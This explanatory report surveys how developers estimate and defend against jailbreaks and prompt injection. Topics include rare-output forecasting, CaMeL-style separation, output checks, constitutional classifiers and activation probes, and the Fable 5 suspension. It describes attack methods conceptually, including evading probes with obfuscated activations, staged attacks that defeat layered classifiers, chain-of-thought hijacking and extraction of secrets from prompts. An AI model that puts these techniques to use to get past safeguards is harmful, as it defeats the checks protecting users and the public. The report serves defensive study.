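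Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To avoid sampling thousands of replies, the researchers usually calculated the probability that Claude would produce one particular harmful sentence. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

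Over all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten, underestimated 72% of the time.

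In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for predicting whether some instruction would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in queries, but a developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would need to forecast a millionfold increase. A line drawn through ten points is also rather imprecise, so a different sample of test queries can change the forecast. The attackers in these experiments drew all their queries from the same source as the testers and didn't adjust them to the model's replies.

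### Outputs too rare to sample

If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a tester who samples inputs at random will almost certainly see no failures and can't tell that model from one that fails once in a trillion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate such small probabilities. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and asked how often random text in a given style would make the model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and they checked the estimates against 4.3 billion runs.

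One approach, importance sampling, is to test suspicious inputs more often than they occur in ordinary use, then correct for the difference. Suppose a chatbot fails on every message containing the word "gazebo" and on no others, and the word occurs in one message in a million. A tester puts it in half her messages. The word is now 500,000 times as common as in ordinary use, so she counts each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. Half her messages fail, so her estimate of the failure rate is 1/2 × 1/500,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate. In general, if p(x) is the probability of an input in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x).

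The other approach works even when testing has found no failures. In its best version, the researchers split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion combinations, and they counted how many would produce the rare token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. But importance sampling doesn't work if the tester can't find an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the probability of each code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

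In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work on the same kind of small model. For the rarest tokens, searches for a triggering input often found none and produced an estimate of zero. Their method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of nine stages, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, but the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than a tenth.

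The staged method was often the most accurate when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more, the method that recombines internal activity could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model should probably prefer overestimates.

All of these results concern single tokens, whereas a harmful answer may take hundreds. A small probability also offers little protection once someone is looking for the input. The word "gazebo" occurs in one message in a million in ordinary use, but an attacker who learns that it triggers a failure can put it in every message.

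### Simulating ordinary use

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its content rules in everyday use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used automatic graders to label the new replies. OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the rule on harassment. Overall, it expected about as many violations as with GPT-5.5, with forbidden sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% and harmful replies about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%.

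OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 times, which is not directly comparable with the much larger errors in forecasts of the worst query. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had done, so the figure measures how faithful the simulation is rather than how well it predicts a new model. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. Violation rates in ordinary traffic are also easier to estimate than the worst query, and OpenAI's larger errors were in the rarer categories.

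Developers can learn little about attacks from the simulation. Everyone in those conversations was writing to GPT-5.5, and only the last reply came from the new model, so nobody had a chance to react to it. The data would not include an attacker who discovered a new jailbreak the day after release. A developer could therefore forecast the rate of harassment almost perfectly and still have no idea how soon someone would find a universal jailbreak.

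### When the attacker samples differently

OpenAI's simulation makes openly an assumption that all these estimates share, which is that future inputs will come from the same source as the test inputs. Let s(x) be the chance that attack x succeeds. A tester who picks attack x with probability p(x) measures

Σₓ p(x) s(x)

while an attacker who picks it with probability q(x) succeeds at the rate

Σₓ q(x) s(x)

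An attacker's success rate can be very different from the tester's, even if the tester has made no mistakes. Suppose that 1,500 test attacks all failed, and 15 of them used scrambled spelling. The upper bound of 0.2% on the success rate applies to an attacker who uses the same mixture of attacks as the tester. For an attacker who uses only scrambled spelling, the bound is 18%, because it comes from just 15 failures. If no tester tried a long series of innocent questions, the results put no limit on how often that would work.

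Spreading the tests evenly helps only with the directions that the tester knows. After 150 failed attacks in each of ten directions, the bound is about 2% for an attacker who picks any one of them, but these tests give no bound for an eleventh direction that the tester missed. Böhme similarly warns that his estimates cover only the inputs his fuzzer can generate.

A tester can also search for the worst attacks instead of sampling typical ones. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss others because the tester looked in the wrong place or the search got stuck. A search that finds nothing doesn't give the probability that a weak point remains, since the tester doesn't know how often the search would find one that exists.

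A developer can check for the problem by bringing in testers who haven't seen the earlier attacks. Suppose her own team's results gave a Good-Turing estimate that 20% of further successful attacks would use a new technique, but 70% of the newcomers' successful attacks do. The estimate may have been correct for attackers who work like her team, but it was far too low for the newcomers, and the next attacker may differ from both groups.

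## Defences that do not depend on predicting the attack

A developer learns little from her tests about attacks that nobody on her team thought of. She can partly compensate by limiting what any attack can achieve. She still has to make assumptions, but they are more about what she is protecting than about the attacker's method.

### Proof against small changes

A classifier has certified robustness on an input if there is a proof that no change below a stated size alters its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such proofs for large image classifiers. Their method adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, has the classifier label them, and returns the most common label.

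Suppose the noise changes each number in the image with standard deviation s, the most common label wins a share p₁ of the copies, and the runner-up wins p₂. Then no change to the image with an L2 size below

R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the outcome of the vote. For s = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because an attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so few votes can change. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker pushes the image straight towards it. Even then, the attacker must move the cloud by 1.16 before half the copies cross. The formula that Ford and colleagues derived for flat boundaries gives the same distance,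 but it only estimates how close an ordinary classifier's nearest error is, whereas the proof guarantees that no smaller shift can change the outcome of the vote.

The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including those nobody has invented, but none outside it. Cohen and colleagues prove that any larger change would fool at least one classifier with the same vote shares. The radius is also small. A change of size 1 can alter one of the image's numbers by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 of them by eight levels each. A slight warp of the picture can exceed that.

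The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The table shows results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for the noise level that worked best at each radius.

| Radius | Images labelled correctly, with a certificate for that radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An ordinarily trained network of the same design labels about 76% of unaltered images correctly.

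Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image on a graphics card and left a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but in one test the system declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker who makes a change just inside the radius can't make the wrong label win, but may be able to bring the vote so close to even that the system declines to answer.

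Certification against small changes suits images better than conversation. "Who is the murderer?" and "Who did it?" can ask the same thing but share only the word "who", while "Who is the publisher?" differs from the first question by one word and is harmless. Certifying a chatbot against small changes in wording would therefore cover few of the rewordings an attacker could use.

### Keeping outside text away from the controls

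*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that guards against prompt injection by separating instructions from data in the software around the model. Suppose the bookshop's owner tells her agent to send Friday's invoice to the address in the supplier's last email.

1. A first model, which sees only her request, writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the invoice.
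2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, a second model reads that text. It has no tools and can only return a value, here an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules, such as one that invoices may go only to known suppliers.

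An email with instructions to forward every invoice to a stranger can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. At most, the email can make the second model return a false address, which the rule may catch. The defence works the same way however the attacker words the email.

CaMeL's protection depends on correct rules and accurate labels. It treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in hostile text bypasses the protection. It doesn't cover harms that consist only of text, such as a misleading contract summary caused by a planted sentence. Its designers also demonstrated two ways private information can leak without any rule being broken. In one, a later step runs only if a private value meets some condition, so an outsider who sees that the step ran learns something about the value.

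Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare the reported trade-offs of several such systems. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without the defence. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended model.

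The loss of seven percentage points depends on AgentDojo's tasks being predictable. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, or a service may email it a code to enter. With each of four underlying models, CaMeL let no attack through but completed none of these tasks, which is the same result as an agent that does nothing.

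More flexible designs did better on these tasks, though not well. DRIFT also plans in advance, but has a model that can approve departures from the plan. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 53% for the undefended agent. Progent, which restricts the tools the agent may call and lets a model update those restrictions during the task, completed 7%. Both kept the attack success rate below 2%, but the attack they faced was fixed.

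The evidence from adaptive attacks is thinner, but it favours separation. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model rewrote each injection six times, using only the success rates of earlier versions. Across ten defences and five models, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed more than any other defence did. PIGuard, the filter that had stopped every fixed attack on Gemini, also stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini in this study, but 28% of the adapted attacks got past it. Adaptation raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues observe that adaptation works better against defences that rely partly on a model's judgement, as DRIFT does, than against fixed rules about where information may flow.

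Narisetty and colleagues attacked the one part of Progent that uses a model by disguising the harmful action as a routine step that should be permitted. The disguised attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, and an undisguised one 4.2%. The disguised attack's low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, because the disguise probably also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. The test used a single small model, and the researchers work for a company that builds defences of this type. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

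Separation is hardest when the user wants outside text to decide what happens. If the owner tells her agent to do everything on a to-do list that her staff share online, she wants it to follow the instructions in that list. Ma and colleagues found that with PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted injections succeeded in 54% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in 17% where the user had specified everything. A system that fixes its plan before reading the list avoids the attack, but it can't do the tasks on the list. The alternative is to ask the owner to approve each item, but people who get many requests soon approve them without reading. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most of the 41 defences it surveys can't support tasks that depend on outside content, and that 33 of them need extra computing.

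### Checking the answer in ordinary code

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a password-like token, in a chatbot's standing instructions and set an attacking model to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round and built each new round on the most successful messages so far. Each reply scored up to 1 point, including 0.3 for each secret it revealed. The table shows how long each of nine configurations lasted.

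| Defence | Round in which the attacker first scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | Within the first 10 |
| Screening of incoming messages by fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's message as data | 84 |
| Instructions that rank the developer above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
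| All of these defences together | Not in 500 rounds, though 23 of 5,000 messages caused minor leaks |
| Output check alone | Not in 500 rounds, with no leaks |
| All of these defences and the output check | Not in 500 rounds, with no leaks |

The output check is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing a piece of the standing instructions. In repeated runs, the two configurations that included it had no leaks. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks in those runs, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

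The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program and the check used much the same criteria. The scoring program counted a leak only when a reply contained one of the secrets, the chatbot's name or a run of words from the instructions. A reply that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the check and counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss rewordings and encodings. Most of the team work for a company that sells security testing. The experiment does show that the attacker's persuasiveness doesn't affect a check of this kind, because the code still blocks the message if he convinces the model to reveal the token.

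Checking a chatbot's replies for forbidden text suits a secret string because the owner can write down exactly what must not appear. If a bookshop's staff discount code is PLUM-4471, the owner can block every reply that contains it or any reversed or encoded form she thinks of. Instructions for making a poison have no fixed form, because a chatbot can word them in many ways.

Even a string can leak in pieces. A customer could narrow down the code's digits with yes-or-no questions, as GPT-Red did with a PIN, without any single answer containing the code. It is safer for the owner to keep the code out of the chatbot's instructions and have the till check what the customer types. Deep and colleagues recommend the same approach because a model can't reveal information it was never given.

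### Classifiers trained from written rules

When the harm lies in the ideas a text conveys, a person or a system has to judge its meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to do this from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of example requests and answers in various languages and styles. The developers then train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second classifier rates an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

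The rules describe the harm, so in principle the classifier can recognise a forbidden answer however the user obtained it. But the defence still depends partly on predicting the attack, because the developers disguised some training examples with known jailbreak techniques, and an unfamiliar disguise may still work.

In an automated test of 10,000 generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. People also tested the guarded model. The table compares three versions, ending with the 2026 successor, which screens traffic in two stages.

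| Version | Red-teaming | Breaches | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Too many for practical use | High |
| Improved version, 2025 | About 3,700 hours in a public challenge | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% |
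| Successor, 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | One serious weak point, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | About 1% |

Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product, the hours are estimates, and some people may achieve far more in an hour than others. The prototype had held for thousands of hours, but a universal jailbreak defeated a somewhat more permissive version within about a week of its opening to the public. That failure is good evidence despite the tests' limits, because a developer would prefer not to report it. The successor faced fewer hours of attack than either earlier version, so its better record doesn't prove that it is stronger.

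The older design judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could make each look harmless on its own. The newer classifier also closed this gap by reading the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

A developer can change such a classifier by rewriting the rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one revision. When classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model. At launch, they blocked almost everything to do with biology, including questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Professional research on viruses and toxins remained blocked,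 because answers to the same questions can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

The classifier depends on its developers having thought of the harm and described it in words that a model will interpret as they do. It also has to interpret the message correctly, and the encrypted prompts that Ball and colleagues studied show that a filter that uses little compute can't always do so.

### Reading the model's internal activity

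An activation classifier, or probe, looks at the numbers inside the model as well as or instead of the text. At some layer, the model represents the conversation as a long list of numbers h. The simplest probe multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant,

score = w · h + b

and flags the exchange if the score is too high. The developer chooses w and b by training on harmless and harmful examples. Since the model has to compute h anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It can therefore screen all traffic and leave the doubtful cases to something more expensive. If the probe passes on 5% of exchanges, and the stronger classifier uses 20% as much computing as the main model, the average extra cost is 5% of 20%, or 1%.

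Probes should plausibly resist disguised requests. An attacker can write a request in cipher, but the model has to work out its meaning to answer, and the probe reads the internal activations that represent that meaning. OpenAI added activation classifiers to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, where they can stop an unsafe answer during generation. The company says the largest model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure doesn't measure how often the safeguards are right, and OpenAI concedes that they get in the way of some harmless users.

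Attackers can target a probe as they can any other classifier. Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, searched for inputs that produced a harmful answer while keeping the model's internal activations within the range the probe accepted. In many cases, the probe went from catching 100% of harmful exchanges to catching none, while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. The attacks used the model's weights to compute these inputs. Someone with only a chat window would have to find one by trial and error.

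### The safety margin

A developer also has to decide how suspicious an exchange must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk requests, such as breaking into a system to test it, are legitimate for some people, but the classifiers are meant to block them too. Low-risk requests include finding software flaws that other models can already find, and benign requests include ordinary debugging. The classifiers deliberately block a large fraction of the low-risk group and, by mistake or caution, some of the benign group. These requests are probably harmless, and blocking them provides a safety margin.

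A margin weakens a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look, truly dangerous ones score 80 or more, and a certain jailbreak lowers every score by 40.

| | Blocks scores of 70 and above | Blocks scores of 30 and above |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous request that scores 90, or 50 with the jailbreak | Gets through | Blocked |
| Requests that the jailbreak unlocks | Those that scored 70 to 100, which includes every dangerous one | Those that scored 30 to 69 |
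| Harmless requests blocked by mistake | Few | All those that scored 30 or more |

With the lower threshold, an attacker who jailbreaks the model still gets nothing he wanted. Anthropic therefore rated the early jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor, including the one that led to the model's brief suspension in June 2026.

The margin resembles the radius in randomised smoothing, but no theorem limits how far a jailbreak can move a score. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 65 would get the same dangerous request through with a score of 25. A technique that hides the subject of a conversation may lower every score to nearly zero, and then no practical margin helps. Attackers can also combine harmless pieces into something harmful, so access to the margin is sometimes useful to them.

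The margin means that ordinary users have some harmless requests blocked. How many depends on how well the classifier tells harmless requests from harmful ones, and the biology update shows that a developer can sometimes narrow the margin by improving the classifier. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally blocks harmful requests, but it gives a figure only for the reduction in false alarms.

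### When layers multiply

Developers combine these defences in the hope that an attack which passes one will fail at the next. The chance that an attack passes two layers is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose that each of two layers misses 100 attacks out of 1,000. If they fail independently, the second misses a tenth of the 100 that passed the first, so ten attacks, or 1%, get through. But if both layers learned from English examples, and each misses the same 100 messages in Zulu, then all 100, or 10%, get through and the second layer adds no protection.

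Multiplying the miss rates of two layers assumes that they fail independently. But an attacker looks for messages that both layers miss, by keeping those that pass the first and searching among them for one that passes the second. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker can also optimise a single message against an agent and its detector at once. Even if the layers do fail independently and together miss only 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past both.

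An attacker needs far fewer attempts if he can tell which layer stopped him. Suppose that one variation in 100 passes each layer. If he sees only that he failed, he needs about 10,000 attempts to pass both. If he can see which layer stopped him, and can solve the layers separately and combine the solutions, he needs about 200. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged attack of this kind, which succeeded on 71% of harmful requests against a model with classifiers on both its input and its output. Earlier attacks had succeeded on none. A developer can make staged attacks harder by giving the same reply whichever layer blocked the request, but then honest users don't learn why they were blocked. People whose request to Fable 5 triggers a classifier receive a notice, which helps honest users understand what happened but also tells an attacker which layer stopped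 him.

Layering defences can help even when the layers share some gaps. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, every instruction-based defence eventually leaked most or all of the secrets when used alone. Combined, without the output check, the defences leaked some harmless phrases but none of the secrets in 5,000 attacks. Layers that check different things are the most likely to fail independently. For example, an encoded message may get past a text classifier, but the rule that a person must approve every payment still applies.

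OpenAI extends the argument to the steps of a crime. Severe harm usually requires several steps to succeed, and the company places barriers throughout the sequence. If a plan needs five answers and each has an independent 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, the plan succeeds about 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak that gets past the safeguards at one step will probably get past them at the others, so developers worry about it more than about any single answer that gets through. OpenAI also runs automated checks for patterns across several conversations, because these may reveal a plan even when no single step is suspicious.

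### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. This might help against any attack, since more steps give the model more chances to detect that something is wrong. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The attacks included planted instructions, long lists of misleading examples and attempts by human red-teamers. The models had not been trained against these attacks. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation for each answer.

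Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped most when the right answer was clear, as in an arithmetic problem with an inserted instruction to give the wrong total. It helped much less with harmful requests that an attacker had reworded to look acceptable, because a model that thinks longer about an ambiguous rule can still decide that the rule allows the request. They also found that attackers could target the reasoning itself, by getting a model to think less or to spend its time on something useless.

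Later tests narrowed the claim further. Tong Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with smaller open models and found a similar benefit, as long as the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. More reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see it, because each additional step is another chance for the model to write down something it should withhold. Hiding the reasoning from users removes much of that risk, but not for an agent that can call tools while it reasons.

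*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits long reasoning by surrounding a harmful request with a long, harmless problem. By the time the model reaches the request, it attends too little to the harm to refuse. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on four reasoning models from different companies. Those models are now more than a year old, and OpenAI maintains that reasoning helps its current models resist attempts to bypass its rules. The experiments support that claim for attacks a careful reader would recognize, but they don't support relying on longer reasoning against an attacker who has designed a message to exploit it.

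## Finding and patching weak points after release

After release, thousands of people try a system in ways its testers never did, and some of them find new attacks. A developer who learns of one can add examples of it to the next round of training, which then covers an attack the developer had not foreseen.

Suppose a customer finds that the bookshop's chatbot will name a murderer if he asks for the name as the answer to a crossword clue. The owner's repair has seven steps:

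1. *Report.* The customer tells her, or she notices strange crossword conversations in her logs.
2. *Reproduce.* She repeats the attack many times, because one success may have been luck.
3. *Judge the severity.* She decides whether to fix the problem tonight, fix it next month or take the chatbot offline.
4. *Generate variants.* A language model writes hundreds of similar attacks, with other novels and other word puzzles, along with harmless questions about crosswords.
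5. *Retrain.* She trains her safety classifier on both sets.
6. *Retest.* She tries the new classifier on fresh variants and on older attacks, since training against one attack can weaken protection against another.
7. *Watch for false alarms.* Customers who want help with an ordinary crossword should still get it.

Developers usually retrain the classifier rather than the main model. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JailbreaksOverTime*), so the model's safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks.

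### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, were the first to measure how far such a repair generalizes. They used six kinds of jailbreak, including requests written in cipher and conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden subject. The defender saw one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per kind, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers trained a small classifier on these variants and on ordinary messages.

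Averaged over three underlying models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions the defender had not seen. For example, the defender saw requests encoded in a simple letter-shifting cipher or in numeric character codes, and the altered version used Morse code.

Both reductions are large, but the difference between them matters when an attacker can retry. If both attacks worked 60% of the time before the repair, the 240-fold reduction would leave the original attack with a 0.25% success rate, and the 15-fold reduction would leave the altered one with 4%. In 25 independent attempts, the attacker would have a 6% chance of succeeding at least once with the original attack and a 64% chance with the altered one.

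Adding the full set of generated variants to the observed examples in the classifier's training data cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12% to about 1.3%, counting both the original kinds of attack and the altered versions. A rival method, in which a language model wrote fixed text patterns to block, also did well against the original kinds, but its performance dropped much more on the altered versions than the classifier's did.

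The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. That result is slightly optimistic, because the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection. The researchers also drew the test attacks from sets they had generated beforehand. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the response worked might design attacks to evade it.

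### Keeping a detector current

Piet and colleagues studied jailbreak detection over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests.

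The detector labelled the new messages itself and then trained on those labels, which worked as well as weekly labelling by people. This is possible because popular jailbreaks change gradually, so last week's detector recognises most of this week's attacks. The method fails on an attack unlike any before it, because the detector labels the attack harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

For those cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor. It splits a suspicious message into the harmful question and the text wrapped around it, attaches that text to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. When both were allowed one false alarm per 100 harmless requests, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the monitor caught some computed strings that the detector missed. The main test covered only single messages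 written by people and assumed attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in a commercial product, the classifier sold by the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies. The company's staff used to need between a few days and two weeks to deal with a new threat, and could handle three or four a month. An automated system now does most of the work. Staff confirm that a threat is real and supply at least 30 examples, which language models use to write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless.

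The harmless half of the examples keeps the classifier from learning a crude rule. When the new threat was help with gambling, every harmless example was also about gambling, so the classifier had to distinguish advice on placing bets from advice on quitting. The system also checks whether the current classifier tends to miss harmful examples or flag harmless ones in the new material, and concentrates training on those errors.

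Ming and colleagues report that each repair takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort. Over two months from April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are a company's figures for its own product, and they include only the threats it detected.

Sangfor's system detects some threats by measuring how far each message lies from the classifier's training data. It groups the most distant messages by similarity and alerts staff when a group reaches 30 messages. One person who uses a new attack only a few times would never produce a group that large. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that instead searches for new research papers on jailbreaks and summarises each attack for its detector, but an attacker who wants to keep using a technique has no reason to publish it.

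### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

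After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the release. The controls barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, no government had previously caused a developer to withdraw a model from the public.

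Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in it. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms, but its announcement didn't include their rate or the classifier's success rate against altered versions of the technique. Peng and colleagues found that repairs were weaker against such altered versions.

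Anthropic denies that the jailbreak was dangerous. It tested weaker models on the same material and found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

The company had a strong interest in that finding because its newest products were off the market, and it decided for itself what counted as the same result. The claim is plausible, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it against the other companies' models. But the comparison covers only what Fable 5 did in the report. Even if weaker models can match those results, that doesn't show what the same technique could have gotten Fable 5 to do on a harder task.

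The government has disclosed much less. *Fable's Return and Fallout* gives national security as the government's reason for the order and quotes a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about "significant progress" in the talks. Neither that article nor Anthropic's announcement includes the government's own assessment of the jailbreak or the standard that the new safeguards had to meet. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old ones that strong, it is unclear why the government insisted on a change.

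The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that time went to the classifier and how much to talks, so the case is poor evidence of how fast a developer can repair a model.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

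- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find the technique?

The total sets a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

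If the answer to the opening question is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The table is based on the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

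| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Attack capability close to that of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
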